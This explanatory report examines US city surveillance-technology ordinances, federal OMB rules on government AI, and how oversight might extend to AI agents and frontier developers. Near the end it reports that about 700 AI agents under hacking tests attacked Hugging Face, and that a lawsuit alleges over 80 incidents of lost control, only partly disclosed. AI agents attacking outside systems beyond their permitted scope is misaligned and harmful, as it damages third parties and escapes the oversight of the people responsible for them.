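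Berkeley's staff want a person to review and authorise every investigative action, and to treat anything AI produces as a lead that needs independent confirmation. Each bidder will therefore have to identify anything its system can do without a person's approval at the time, according to the City of Berkeley's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Submissions for Community Video Streams and Investigative Software* (2026). Without those answers, the council would have to rely on sales material for this information. But the answers will describe the product only as it was at the time of the bid, so the contract would also have to require the supplier to update them and wait for approval before switching on anything new.

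## Why have some cities weakened these laws while others adopt them?

Cities have mostly weakened these laws when a mayor wanted to spare police and other departments the work of review, and have mostly adopted new ones after a dispute over particular cameras. Staff in San Francisco and San Diego had a fair complaint about the workload, but both cities could have reduced it without exempting some of the most intrusive tools.

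### San Francisco's ballot measure

San Francisco's voters made the biggest change to their city's law in March 2024, when about 54% of them approved Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed had put on the ballot. According to the San Francisco Controller's Office, police no longer need an approved policy for body cameras, for street cameras that the chief authorises, or for drones in vehicle chases, even if software identifies faces in the drone's video. They can also try other new technology for a year before proposing a policy, and then keep using it until the policy is approved or rejected. As a result, a supervisor with doubts about a tool has to find a majority to stop it, whereas the 2019 ordinance required police to get majority approval before using it.

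Breed argued that officers spent too much time on paperwork and too little on the street. Civil liberties groups objected that police would be testing surveillance on residents who had no say in it. The Controller's Office later largely sided with the critics, warning that the exemptions for criminal justice departments raise the risk of improper monitoring and of profiling by race or religion, and could expose the city to lawsuits.

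Proposition E also loosened the rules on car chases and reduced the reports officers write after using force. Voters had to accept or reject all of it together, so the result doesn't show that most of them wanted less oversight of cameras.

In December 2024 the Board of Supervisors made its own changes. It sensibly dropped the extra step of sending each draft policy to the City Attorney and the mayor. It also cut departments' reports to once every two years and let them leave out costs and data recipients. The cuts to the reports saved a little work but removed two of the facts that supervisors most need.

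### San Diego's list of 400 tools

San Diego's council began weakening its ordinance before final passage. In June 2022 it voted 5–4 to exempt police officers for their work on federal task forces, Voice of San Diego reported. Officers on these task forces sign confidentiality agreements, which the ordinance would have voided. The police chief said this would leave him "no choice" but to withdraw his officers, according to KPBS's *San Diego's surveillance ordinance delayed, amended by City Council* (2022). Geneviève Jones-Wright, a former public defender who supported the ordinance, called the late amendment "an ambush".

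San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024), the amended version of the law, gives the exemption a wide scope. It defines a federal task force to include collaboration with state employees, and the police chief decides which officers to assign. The 2022 amendment also capped the legal fees that a winning plaintiff can recover. The cap is now $15,000, and fees in a contested case could easily exceed it.

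The workload of reviewing surveillance tools led to the next changes. The original ordinance gave departments one year to get approval for every surveillance tool they already used, and it defined them very broadly. By late 2023 the city's list had more than 300 entries, including Google Maps and software for sending email newsletters, KPBS reported. Mayor Todd Gloria complained in Inside San Diego's *From the Mayor's Desk* that the law also covered the emergency dispatch system and the key cards that airport staff use to open doors. He estimated that reviewing each tool took about six months and included nine community meetings, one in each council district.

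The police alone had about 70 tools. Governing calculated that holding a separate meeting in every district for each tool would have required more than 600 meetings.

In July 2023 the council voted unanimously to give departments until September 2026. No existing tool had reached the council by the time of that vote, KPBS reported. In January 2024 the council voted 6–2 for a much longer set of amendments, which narrowed the definition of surveillance technology. The majority argued that the law put uncontroversial tools through a slow review, and civil liberties activists agreed that some items could be exempt, according to Axios (2024).

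The amended ordinance has 17 exemptions. Few people would object to exempting printers, payroll software or medical equipment. But the list also includes police records systems, databases that other government agencies run, and fixed security cameras that protect city buildings. The last exemption covers software that the police use to analyse data from any approved or exempted tool.

That last exemption could become the most important. Suppose the council approves plate readers so that officers can find stolen cars. The police could later add software that searches the same records for cars that often travel together, without a separate review. Berkeley's council had to vote on this general kind of investigative software. The exemption may also explain why San Diego decided that its ordinance didn't cover the Flock product that combines police data from several sources.

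In the 2024 amendments, the council kept its vote on each tool that remained covered, the annual review, and the right to sue, so EFF overstated the change when it called the amendments a "stunning reversal". A plaintiff who wins can still recover at least $1,000 in damages, which San Francisco's ordinance doesn't offer. The amended law also let the council end the plate readers in November 2026.

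### Was the work really unmanageable?

The cost of complying with San Diego's ordinance looks more manageable than the one-year deadline. The San Diego Office of the Independent Budget Analyst's *Fiscal Impacts Associated with Proposed Surveillance Ordinance* (2022) started from a list of about 400 tools that departments had drawn up. Most departments had fewer than ten, and the analyst thought they could absorb the work. The police, with more than half the list, and the City Attorney's Office, with 50 to 60 tools, might need one or two extra employees, at $100,000 to $150,000 each. The city had already budgeted $162,000 for a manager to run the programme.

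Even if both offices had hired two people at the top rate, the total would have been $762,000 a year. That figure leaves out lawsuits, outside consultants and the cost of replacing any tool the council refused, none of which the analyst could estimate. It is also a forecast based on a list that nobody had checked for duplicates, so it can't show what the city later spent.

Before the ordinance took effect, the analyst had suggested ways to reduce the work. The city could hold joint or online community meetings, combine the annual reports, and skip them for tools that don't affect civil rights, such as video-call software. The police similarly planned to present all 70 or so tools at one event, with a video link to a second location. That would have avoided hundreds of meetings, but residents could hardly have discussed 70 tools properly in one evening.

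The San Diego Union-Tribune (2024) reported that some advocates blamed the city for the delays. The city had not produced a definitive list of its tools and had left a seat on the Privacy Advisory Board empty for a long time. By the newspaper's count, only the streetlight camera and plate-reader network had completed the process, which took eight months. KPBS's *Gloria pushes for substantial changes to San Diego's surveillance technology rules* (2023) had put the number at "a handful".

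By December 2025 the council had 54 police tools to renew, so the process became workable once departments had more time and a shorter list. The council could have stopped after the first change and a few obvious exemptions. The Google Maps example was a good reason to rewrite the definition, but not to exempt software that analyses everyone's licence plate records.

### Virginia, Baltimore and the power of the states

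Virginia's legislature reversed itself much faster. From July 2021, local police could not buy or use facial recognition unless the legislature passed a law specifically allowing it. A year later, a new law replaced this near-total ban with regulation, letting police use the technology for listed purposes such as identifying a suspect or a victim. The software must have scored at least 98% accuracy in a federal test, and departments must publish yearly reports. Officers also can't use a match to establish probable cause for a warrant, which is a stricter protection than many American cities have.

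Baltimore's 2021 ordinance barred most city agencies, businesses and residents from using facial recognition, but it expired at the end of 2022 because the council chose not to extend it. An expiry date helps whoever benefits if the council does nothing. An expiring ban helps the agency or company that wants the technology, while residents who want a tool gone benefit if its authorisation expires.

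A state can weaken a city's surveillance ordinance without striking it down, by putting the most important users of surveillance technology outside the city's authority. Baltimore's ban never covered the police, because state law controlled the police department. California law similarly limits what San Francisco can demand of its sheriff and district attorney.

States can also add duties that work against local limits. By 1 December 2026, Texas county sheriffs must request or sign agreements that let officers carry out some immigration enforcement, according to Strategic Partnerships' *Austin adopts TRUST Act as Texas cities split on license plate readers* (2026). A Texas city council can restrict its own police, but the county sheriff doesn't answer to it. Texas bills to regulate police use of plate readers failed to advance in the last legislative session, so for now each city writes its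 own rules.

### San Jose sorts tools by risk

San Francisco's ordinance requires the same review for a park's visitor counter as for a drone. Auditors in the city Controller's Office proposed addressing overwork differently, by spending less time reviewing harmless tools and more time reviewing dangerous ones. They recommended that the Board of Supervisors allow a system like San Jose's.

In San Jose, the city's Digital Privacy Office first assesses the proposed use of a tool on three questions.

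- What will the city do with the information? Planning youth programmes counts as lower risk than catching and punishing offenders.
- How personal is the information? Anonymous data carry the least risk, names and addresses carry more, and health or criminal records carry the most.
- Do people know about the collection, and have they agreed to it? Recorded consent lowers the risk, and collection with little or no notice raises it.

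If an existing use plan doesn't already cover the proposal, the risk rating determines what the department must do next.

| Requirement | Low risk | Middle risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written use plan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public comment online | No | Yes | Yes |
| In-person community outreach | No | No | Yes |
| Review by the city manager and council | No | No | Yes |
| Annual report | No | Yes | Yes |

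The park counter would probably be approved with minimal review, because it collects no names and isn't used to punish anyone. A police drone with facial recognition would go to the council. The privacy office can also reject a use or require changes to the plan, such as limits on what data the department collects.

The auditors argued that this model would let San Francisco streamline approvals, but their staffing figures suggest that it may not be cheap. San Jose's privacy and AI team had four full-time employees and one part-time employee, compared with one in San Francisco. The comparison is rough because San Jose's team presumably also does AI work unrelated to surveillance. Still, San Jose's better reports may be due as much to its larger staff as to its risk ratings.

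San Francisco's Board rejected the recommendation. It acknowledged that risk tiers can be efficient, but said that the city had already updated the ordinance after Proposition E and that COIT, the technology committee, had "already adopted a risk-based approach in practice". It also said the city treats all surveillance technologies as having risk, to be fair and consistent across departments.

Those two statements are hard to reconcile, because the auditors had criticised treating every tool alike. Consistency is also a weak argument in a city where a tool's exemption can depend on which department owns it. The auditors recorded the recommendation as contested and plan to revisit it in a later audit, though COIT's staff agreed to study other methods, including risk tiers, by June 2026.

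### Who decides that a tool is low risk?

A better reason for the Board to refuse would have been that a risk system gives a lot of power to whoever does the rating. A low rating can spare a department months of work and a public argument. If departments rated their own tools, they would have a strong incentive to rate them harmless. New York's police did something similar when they placed new devices under old policies.

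San Jose reduces this danger by having its privacy office assign the ratings, although that office works for the same city government. The tiers also do not guarantee that the council will reject a risky tool. In March 2026, the council voted unanimously to keep the city's license plate readers with tighter rules, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026).

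Austin's new ordinance, which covers every city department, grew out of a resolution with a similar weakness. Under a draft of Austin City Council's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), the city manager's office would assess each tool, and the council would not have to approve those found to pose "no or minimal" risk. To prevent abuse, the draft listed ten factors that would count strongly against such a finding. These included indiscriminate collection of data about people doing nothing illegal (for example, by plate readers), a record of violations elsewhere, and data that a company could use to train AI.

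Specific factors like these make a dishonest rating harder to defend, but someone still has to see the rating. The draft tied publication of each assessment to the council meeting that would consider the tool, so it was unclear when the public would see an assessment that made a council vote unnecessary.

San Diego's amended ordinance offers a useful alternative. Its Privacy Advisory Board, whose members come from outside the departments, ranks the older tools by their possible effect on civil rights, and departments generally submit the highest-ranked ones first. The ranking sets only the order of review. A city could go further by letting a similar board assign the risk ratings and letting any council member demand a vote on a tool rated low.

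### New laws in 2026

Some cities were adopting their first surveillance laws while others were cutting theirs back. Austin's council passed its ordinance 10–0 on 23 April 2026, with one member absent, according to the vote tracker Y'ALL, City Hall (2026). *Austin surveillance guidelines passed* (Thompson, 2026) reports that residents had objected to plate readers and to a $2 million contract for security trailers in city parks, a proposal staff withdrew twice. The city also planned to let its Flock contract expire that June.

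The ordinance's sponsor, Chito Vela, proposed two late changes in *Item 29*, a message to the other council members. The public would get four weeks instead of two to read the documents before a vote, and the city manager would have to report emergency use within 60 days instead of 120. Council member Marc Duchen had complained in February that members had about three days to understand a 17-page policy, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council passes TRUST Act to create framework*. He voted for the final law in April.

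The city council of Quincy, Massachusetts, approved an ordinance on 9 November that gives councillors more oversight of surveillance tools. It also requires a public hearing before the city signs a contract with a new surveillance company, according to Boston 25 News' *Quincy approves new rules for surveillance cameras, license plate readers* (2026). The city had already deactivated its Flock cameras, but residents worried that the mayor would replace them overnight.

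New Bedford, also in Massachusetts, acted after a police review found that an officer had allegedly used the cameras to track her ex-girlfriend. The police suspended the system, and the council asked the city to remove or cover all 20 cameras, according to GBH's *Flock cameras may not be worth the civil liberties trade off* (2026). In September the council passed a temporary ordinance to keep them off. Councillor Shane Burgo said he wanted regulation instead of a permanent ban, according to Lennon's *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown* (2026).

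New Bedford Mayor Jon Mitchell didn't renew the city's contract for Flock license plate cameras, which expired on 12 November, but he vetoed the council's ban on them. He offered his own ordinance as a possible "national model", but an ACLU lawyer disputed that description, according to *Mitchell puts forth his own license plate reader ordinance* (Bianchi, 2026). The council overrode the veto on 25 November by 8 votes to 3, the narrowest margin sufficient for an override, according to *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (Focal News, 2026). That article gives no end date for the ban, although the council had earlier described the measure as temporary.

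The outcome is less settled in other cities. Providence's council voted on 3 December to bar police from using Flock's cameras, but the mayor has promised a veto, according to *Providence City Council Bans Flock License Plate Readers* (Focal News, 2026). Councils in Cincinnati and Bloomington, Indiana, have taken steps that do not create binding surveillance laws. Cincinnati's council adopted a motion in September seeking guidelines for plate readers, cameras and drones (Steffen, 2026, *City council is looking to restrict surveillance technology in Cincinnati. Here's how*). In Bloomington, a council resolution stated an intention to write an ordinance covering every supplier, after the city had given a resident heavily redacted copies of its Flock contract (Indiana Daily Student, 2026).

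Banning one company's cameras is also different from passing a surveillance ordinance. More than a dozen Massachusetts municipalities had switched off Flock's cameras or ended their contracts by September, according to WBUR's *Amid community pushback, law enforcement defends Flock cameras* (2026). Police in those without a general surveillance law may be able to buy another company's system without a council vote. Austin's and Quincy's rules will still apply when the supplier changes.

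### Crime, cost or politics?

San Francisco and San Diego kept their ordinances but exempted some tools from them. Their mayors led the main changes and presented them as ways to reduce administrative work. Residents would probably have objected more to an open repeal, while few people follow a change to the definition of a records system.

Crime explains some of the retreats. New Orleans reversed its facial recognition ban as homicides rose, and Virginia changed its law when murder rates were high across the country. Crime explains San Francisco's vote less well, because reported crime there had fallen in 2023, the year before the vote, although voters may still have felt unsafe. San Diego's mayor mainly cited key cards and Google Maps when he argued for changing his city's law in 2024.

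Cost is an even weaker explanation. San Francisco rejected a model that its auditors thought would use staff time better. San Diego's budget analyst had given the city a list of cheaper procedures before the ordinance took effect. If the main aim had been to save money, simplifying the reviews of harmless tools would have been the obvious first step. Instead, San Francisco's Proposition E exempted drones that may use facial recognition.

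Politics fits the evidence best, particularly in San Diego. The council there narrowed its law in 2024, during a debate over office software, then used the same law in 2026 to end the use of license plate readers, during a debate over immigration enforcement and police searches. Most of the new laws also followed a dispute over Flock's cameras. But this evidence comes from a few well-documented places, several of which had more than one reason to act, so it can't show how much each cause contributed.

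The new laws haven't yet drawn the complaint that led cities to weaken the older ones. Austin's February resolution gave departments 270 days to write policies for their surveillance tools. If the final ordinance kept that limit and the period began when it passed, the deadline falls in January 2027. San Diego's departments had a year, and none of their existing tools reached the council in time.

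## Which features could govern other AI that governments use?

Public inventories, written justifications, usage logs and scheduled votes could work for most AI that governments buy. A city can refuse to pay for software that screens benefit claims, just as it can for plate readers, so it has the same leverage over both suppliers. Rules that depend on a fixed description of the tool are harder to extend, since many newer products do several jobs and change every few months.

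### Ben Green's proposal

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) presents a detailed plan for extending the ordinances. Agencies would have to justify an algorithm in writing and win democratic approval before using it in high-stakes decisions, such as which families to investigate for child neglect.

Many governments rely instead on human oversight, in which a person reviews or makes each decision that an algorithm informs. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that staff can use their own discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful".

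Green argues that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. They tend to defer to automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, which is called automation bias. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often make the opposite mistake and override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, and explaining an algorithm's advice can make people trust it more when it is wrong. Agencies also usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, so the staff they ask to catch its mistakes are worse at the task than it is.

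Human oversight also gives managers someone to blame. After a false face match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief said "what failed was a horrible investigation". Green places more of the responsibility on the police leaders and companies that put the software into use.

Under Green's plan, an agency would first have to show that an algorithm suits the decision. The plan would ban some uses. Software could do most of the work when a decision follows clear rules and the algorithm is reliable, but people should decide alone when a decision needs individual judgement and the algorithm is unreliable. In cases between these two, the agency would have to show by experiment that its staff decide better with the algorithm than without it. An elected or otherwise accountable body would then review the evidence. Green's model for cities is the 2018 surveillance ordinance of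 Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gives the city council the final vote.

The evidence against human oversight is strong but not uniform. One evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff corrected many of its errors. Most of the studies concern risk scores and face matches, so they don't show how well people would check the work of current AI systems. Checking that work could well be harder, because people pay less attention when mistakes are rare. Agencies are also short of people to do the checking. In October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

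The plan's approval requirement has the same weaknesses as the ordinances it copies. City councils have approved surveillance tools based on thin reports, and nothing suggests they would read a report on a benefits algorithm more closely. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests a process modelled on notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposal and must respond to the public's comments. This is weaker than a council vote because the agency still makes the decision, although courts can check whether it took the comments seriously.

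### Knowing that a tool contains an algorithm

None of this helps if nobody realises that a product contains an algorithm. In Seattle, researchers found that the staff running the surveillance ordinance did not consider any tool on the city's list to be algorithmic, although several used machine learning, including facial recognition and software that reads text in images. The staff had concentrated on what data each tool collected, which is what their ordinance covered.

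The same research team then designed a guide for residents, which Katell, Dailey and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists*, describe. It has three parts:

- a flowchart for working out whether a product is a surveillance tool, an automated decision system or both, and what it does
- a list of questions about how the product could fail, and how it could discriminate even when it works as designed
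- an interactive demonstration of how facial recognition works and how its training data can cause harm

The team had planned the toolkit for government employees, but a civil rights group working with them persuaded them to write for community organisers instead. Data scientists who reviewed drafts asked for precise terms such as "classification", while organisers who reviewed them found that language overwhelming.

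Katell and colleagues report how they designed the toolkit, so their paper isn't evidence that it has changed any purchase. The toolkit works only if the city publishes enough information for residents to answer the questions. The Seattle finding matters for anyone copying these laws because a definition based on collecting data about people could miss software that scores records the city already holds. A wider law would also have to cover tools that influence decisions about people.

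### What federal agencies must do

The federal government uses a definition of this kind. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued the current version in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Most agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including identifying suspects, tracking vehicles in public over time and detecting benefit fraud.

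For each high-impact use, an agency must test the AI before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the operators and offer appeals where appropriate. These duties resemble those in a surveillance ordinance, but the agency that wants the AI also approves it.

| | Typical approval ordinance | OMB's federal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the risk? | The elected council | An official in the agency |
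| What can the public do? | Comment before the vote | Give feedback, "where appropriate" |
| Who reviews the impact report? | Often an advisory commission | Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the AI |
| Are trials exempt? | Usually not | Yes, if they are small, short and certified by the agency's chief AI officer |
| What happens if the tool changes? | New vote for a new purpose, in some cities | New assessment after a "significant modification" |
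| What happens after a violation? | Residents can sue, in some cities | The agency must stop using the AI, but the public gains no right to enforce this |

OMB's rule on changes to AI systems is better than most cities' rules. It defines a significant modification as one that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. Berkeley's ordinance has no such test for deciding when a "manner" of use is new.

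An agency's chief AI officer can also waive any of the precautions if following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

### Have agencies complied?

Federal agencies have complied unevenly, much like city police departments. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the precautions in place or stop using the AI. That month, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and published the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs had completed the required entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had withdrawn or retired four others. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update. Homeland Security's high-impact AI includes an app that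 identifies people by matching their photos against a database.

Even a complete entry proves little, because agencies answer most of the questions about precautions by multiple choice, including whether they have tested the AI or had it independently reviewed (OMB, *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, 2025). The San Francisco fire department's report that it had used its drones "according to policy" could have satisfied a form like that.

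Other agencies avoided the precautions by reclassifying systems as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this with two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These decisions may have been right, since an assistant that drafts emails rarely determines anyone's rights. FedScoop found that agencies hardly ever used waivers. One likely reason is that reclassifying a system lifts all the precautions, while a waiver lifts only those it names.

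The 2025 federal inventory lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies (ExecutiveGov, *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*, 2026). Agencies rated 445 of these, about 12%, as high-impact (GovExec, 2026). They decided that another 110 were not high-impact, although those uses are on OMB's list of AI presumed to be high-impact (*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, 2026).

The inventories have had gaps for years. In an earlier audit of 23 agencies, GAO, which audits the government for Congress, told 15 to correct or complete theirs. The clearest recent case is the Small Business Administration, which had reported no high-impact AI. In September 2026 its inspector general found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact AI and that its inventory left out a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The agency had signed a $300,000 contract with the data company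 Palantir in January for a fraud prevention pilot. Managers told the inspector general that the fraud detection wasn't high-impact, although it could flag people's loans as fraudulent (FedScoop, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026). OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes detecting fraud against government services. The agency agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

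### States and cities have less in place

State rules on government AI often cover one technology. Washington State's 2020 law on facial recognition lets state and local agencies use it in certain circumstances if a person meaningfully reviews high-impact decisions. Green notes that the law also requires an assessment in advance, which is more than many human oversight rules require. But the law's main protection when a decision is made is still human review, and Green thinks people can't provide the meaningful review it calls for.

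*Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) concludes that cities generally lack compulsory registries of algorithms, standard impact assessments and dedicated channels for complaints about AI decisions. Only ten of the 30 government AI cases it studied are municipal, so it can't show what share of cities lack these safeguards. Its conclusion is consistent with the ordinances, which cover only surveillance. Seattle's ordinance is one of the strongest, but it probably doesn't apply to the AI that the city uses to check building plans.

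None of the ten municipal governments develops complex AI entirely by itself. Most buy finished products or work with universities and nonprofits, so the contract may be a city's best chance to set conditions. The federal government's central purchasing agency also took this approach in autumn 2026, when it issued a long-awaited contract clause for AI. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) collects reactions from outside experts, who welcomed the clause but worried about how it would work in practice.

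### A city buys an AI agent

Suppose a city buys a general-purpose AI agent, a program that uses other software to carry out multi-step tasks. This one can search city records, summarise video and draft reports. The clerk's office wants to use it to find old planning decisions, the housing office to summarise tenants' files, and the police to review body camera footage and draft incident reports. The conclusions below about this hypothetical case are inferences from how the ordinances have handled simpler tools.

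San Francisco's ordinance would probably cover the agent, because it processes information about identifiable people. San Diego's might not cover police use of it, because the city council exempted software that analyses data from approved tools.

An inventory would still work if the city listed each use instead of the product. Residents would learn almost nothing from the entry "AI agent, all departments". OMB already lets federal agencies report common uses collectively, including drafting documents, summarising long reports and searching agency information. Agencies must still list a high-impact use separately, but they can do this only if someone notices that a drafting tool is being used that way.

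Rules that name specific uses would also work for AI agents. The council could let the housing office use the agent to summarise a tenant's file for a repair request, but forbid using it to decide whom to evict. The list of uses would have to be complete, as San Diego's privacy board wanted for plate readers, because staff can ask an agent for almost anything in ordinary language.

An AI agent's logs might even be more informative than a plate reader's, because they can include the full request, the files the agent opened and the draft it wrote. But the city would have to keep those logs. Federal agencies do not have to apply their records retention rules to AI that staff use for "personal convenience", according to National Archives guidance described in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026). If a city made the same exception, an auditor might find no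 record of how an officer had produced a report.

The annual review would still give the council a chance to end the programme, although by then several departments might depend on it.

A fixed list of functions would be the first feature of these ordinances to fail if they were applied to AI agents. San Francisco's supervisors can approve a drone knowing roughly what it does, but an agent gains new abilities whenever someone connects it to another database. They would do better to approve which records the agent may read, which systems it may change, and which actions need a person's permission. If the police later wanted to connect the agent to license plate records, they would need another vote, even if the supplier had changed nothing.

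One policy per tool would also fail, because a policy that covered both the clerk and the police would probably be as vague as those New York's inspector general couldn't audit. The city needs a short common policy on security and logs, and a separate policy for each sensitive use.

Yearly reports would often be out of date. If the supplier replaced the underlying model in March and again in August, the average error rate for the year would not show how accurate the current version was. The city could instead keep a few hundred old files whose correct answers it knows, and run them through the agent after every update. The contract would have to require notice of updates and let the city refuse any update that performed worse on those files.

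The police would presumably promise that an officer checks every draft. Under Green's approach, the city would test that promise before the purchase. It could give officers 50 drafts along with the footage, with a deliberate mistake in ten of the drafts, and count how many mistakes they caught. If officers missed most of them, the council would know that the safeguard didn't work.

### Would this slow down useful services?

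Delaying some AI tools for review would hurt people. Dedyaev describes a fire department whose staff finish reports in minutes instead of hours, and a water utility that cut the time to analyse video of a sewer section from 75 minutes to ten. If sewer software had to go through the six-month review that San Diego's mayor complained about, more pipes might burst and nobody's rights would be better protected.

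OMB makes a similar argument when it tells agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements". Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that federal AI adoption has sped up but still faces clear bottlenecks and remains concentrated in a few large agencies.

Risk tiers like San Jose's solve much of this problem. If the federal ratings were right, reviewers could concentrate on 12% of the uses and skip the rest. With such tiers, a city could approve sewer software in a day.

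But tiers work only if agencies rate their AI correctly, and agencies have room to argue about the ratings. OMB accepts that AI can be high-impact even when a person makes the final decision, but the AI's output must be a "principal basis" for that decision, so an agency can reply that its staff merely consult it. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes screening applicants for federal jobs. Yet in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, as reported in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). If Green is right that people defer to automated advice, a score that staff merely consult may still decide the outcome.

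Tiers also can't speed up a service that is both valuable and risky. Los Angeles County uses a model to find households likely to lose their homes, so staff can offer help before an eviction. Dedyaev reports substantially less homelessness among participants than among similar households that got no help, though the help itself may matter more than the model. The model combines health, housing, employment and social service records, which would put it in the top tier under almost any tiered system. A six-month review could leave some families homeless, while skipping it would let the county combine such sensitive records without public scrutiny.

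A short trial is a reasonable compromise if it ends automatically, unlike the one in San Francisco's Proposition E. A county could start using the model to help families at once, but switch it off after six months unless the elected board had seen the results and voted to continue.

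## Which features could apply to the companies that build the most capable models?

Most of the features could apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and several already do in a weaker form. The hardest feature to apply is the council's vote before a department uses a tool. No public body gets such a vote on a new model under California's law, New York's law, or the safety accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026.

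### How a developer differs from a police department

A city council can end a plate-reader programme by refusing to pay for it. A frontier developer has customers and investors worldwide and doesn't need any one city's money, so a government that wants to control what the developer builds has to pass a law.

A developer can also use a model long before selling it, so a review at the point of sale can come too late to prevent harm. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when about 700 of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The attack lasted two and a half days, according to a complaint by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

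A model's purpose is also harder to define. A council can approve license plate readers for finding stolen cars and forbid other uses. A general-purpose model drafts letters, writes software and answers chemistry questions, so a reviewer can't judge it by weighing the benefits and harms of a single use.

The biggest difference may be that private companies hold the evidence. Outsiders uncovered police violations in Seattle, Austin and New Orleans through public records requests, which nobody can file with a private company. Bonta's complaint states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta also alleges the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information",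 blog posts and redacted messages. These are one side's claims in a new lawsuit, but if a state with subpoena powers has trouble getting the records, a volunteer privacy commission would be very unlikely to get them.

### The rules developers already face

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure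 more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

Developers must normally report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, but the act counts a developer's loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. This is probably why the Hugging Face attack triggered no duty to disclose it, a gap reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI revealed the attack anyway. In August it asked California to extend the law, which it had once opposed, to models in training or testing. Its proposal is fairly narrow, covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise confidential information.

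New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU must document it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open models. The act presumes that a model trained using more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, order a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.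 However, the act exempts most research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how far the act would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and told his advisers to draft a bill that would override them. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and California has kept investigating. The California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that the state was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with its laws.

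Trump's order told the drafters to exempt state rules on how governments buy and use AI, so surveillance ordinances may well survive a federal law that displaces SB 53. At least in California, cities could not replace the displaced rules themselves, because SB 53 already bars them from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

| Feature of the local laws | Nearest rule for developers | Status in December 2026 |
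|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Federal review before release | Voluntary, with no power to block |
| Public inventory | SB 53's report on each new model | In force, for released models |
| Written policy | SB 53's safety framework | In force, written by the company |
| Periodic reauthorisation | SB 53's yearly review of the framework | In force, done by the company |
| Independent reader of logs | EU evaluations; auditors under the White House accord | EU power in force; companies to hire auditors by 31 December |
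| Outside enforcement | Fines under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act | California and EU in force; New York from January 2027 |
| Whistleblower protection | SB 53 and an EU directive | In force, for certain staff and certain disclosures |
| Bans on named uses | AI Act's list of prohibited practices | In force since February 2025 |

### Approval, and approving again

An executive order of June 2026 created the American review in the table. Developers can give national security agencies early access to their models that are best at hacking, but the agencies can't approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

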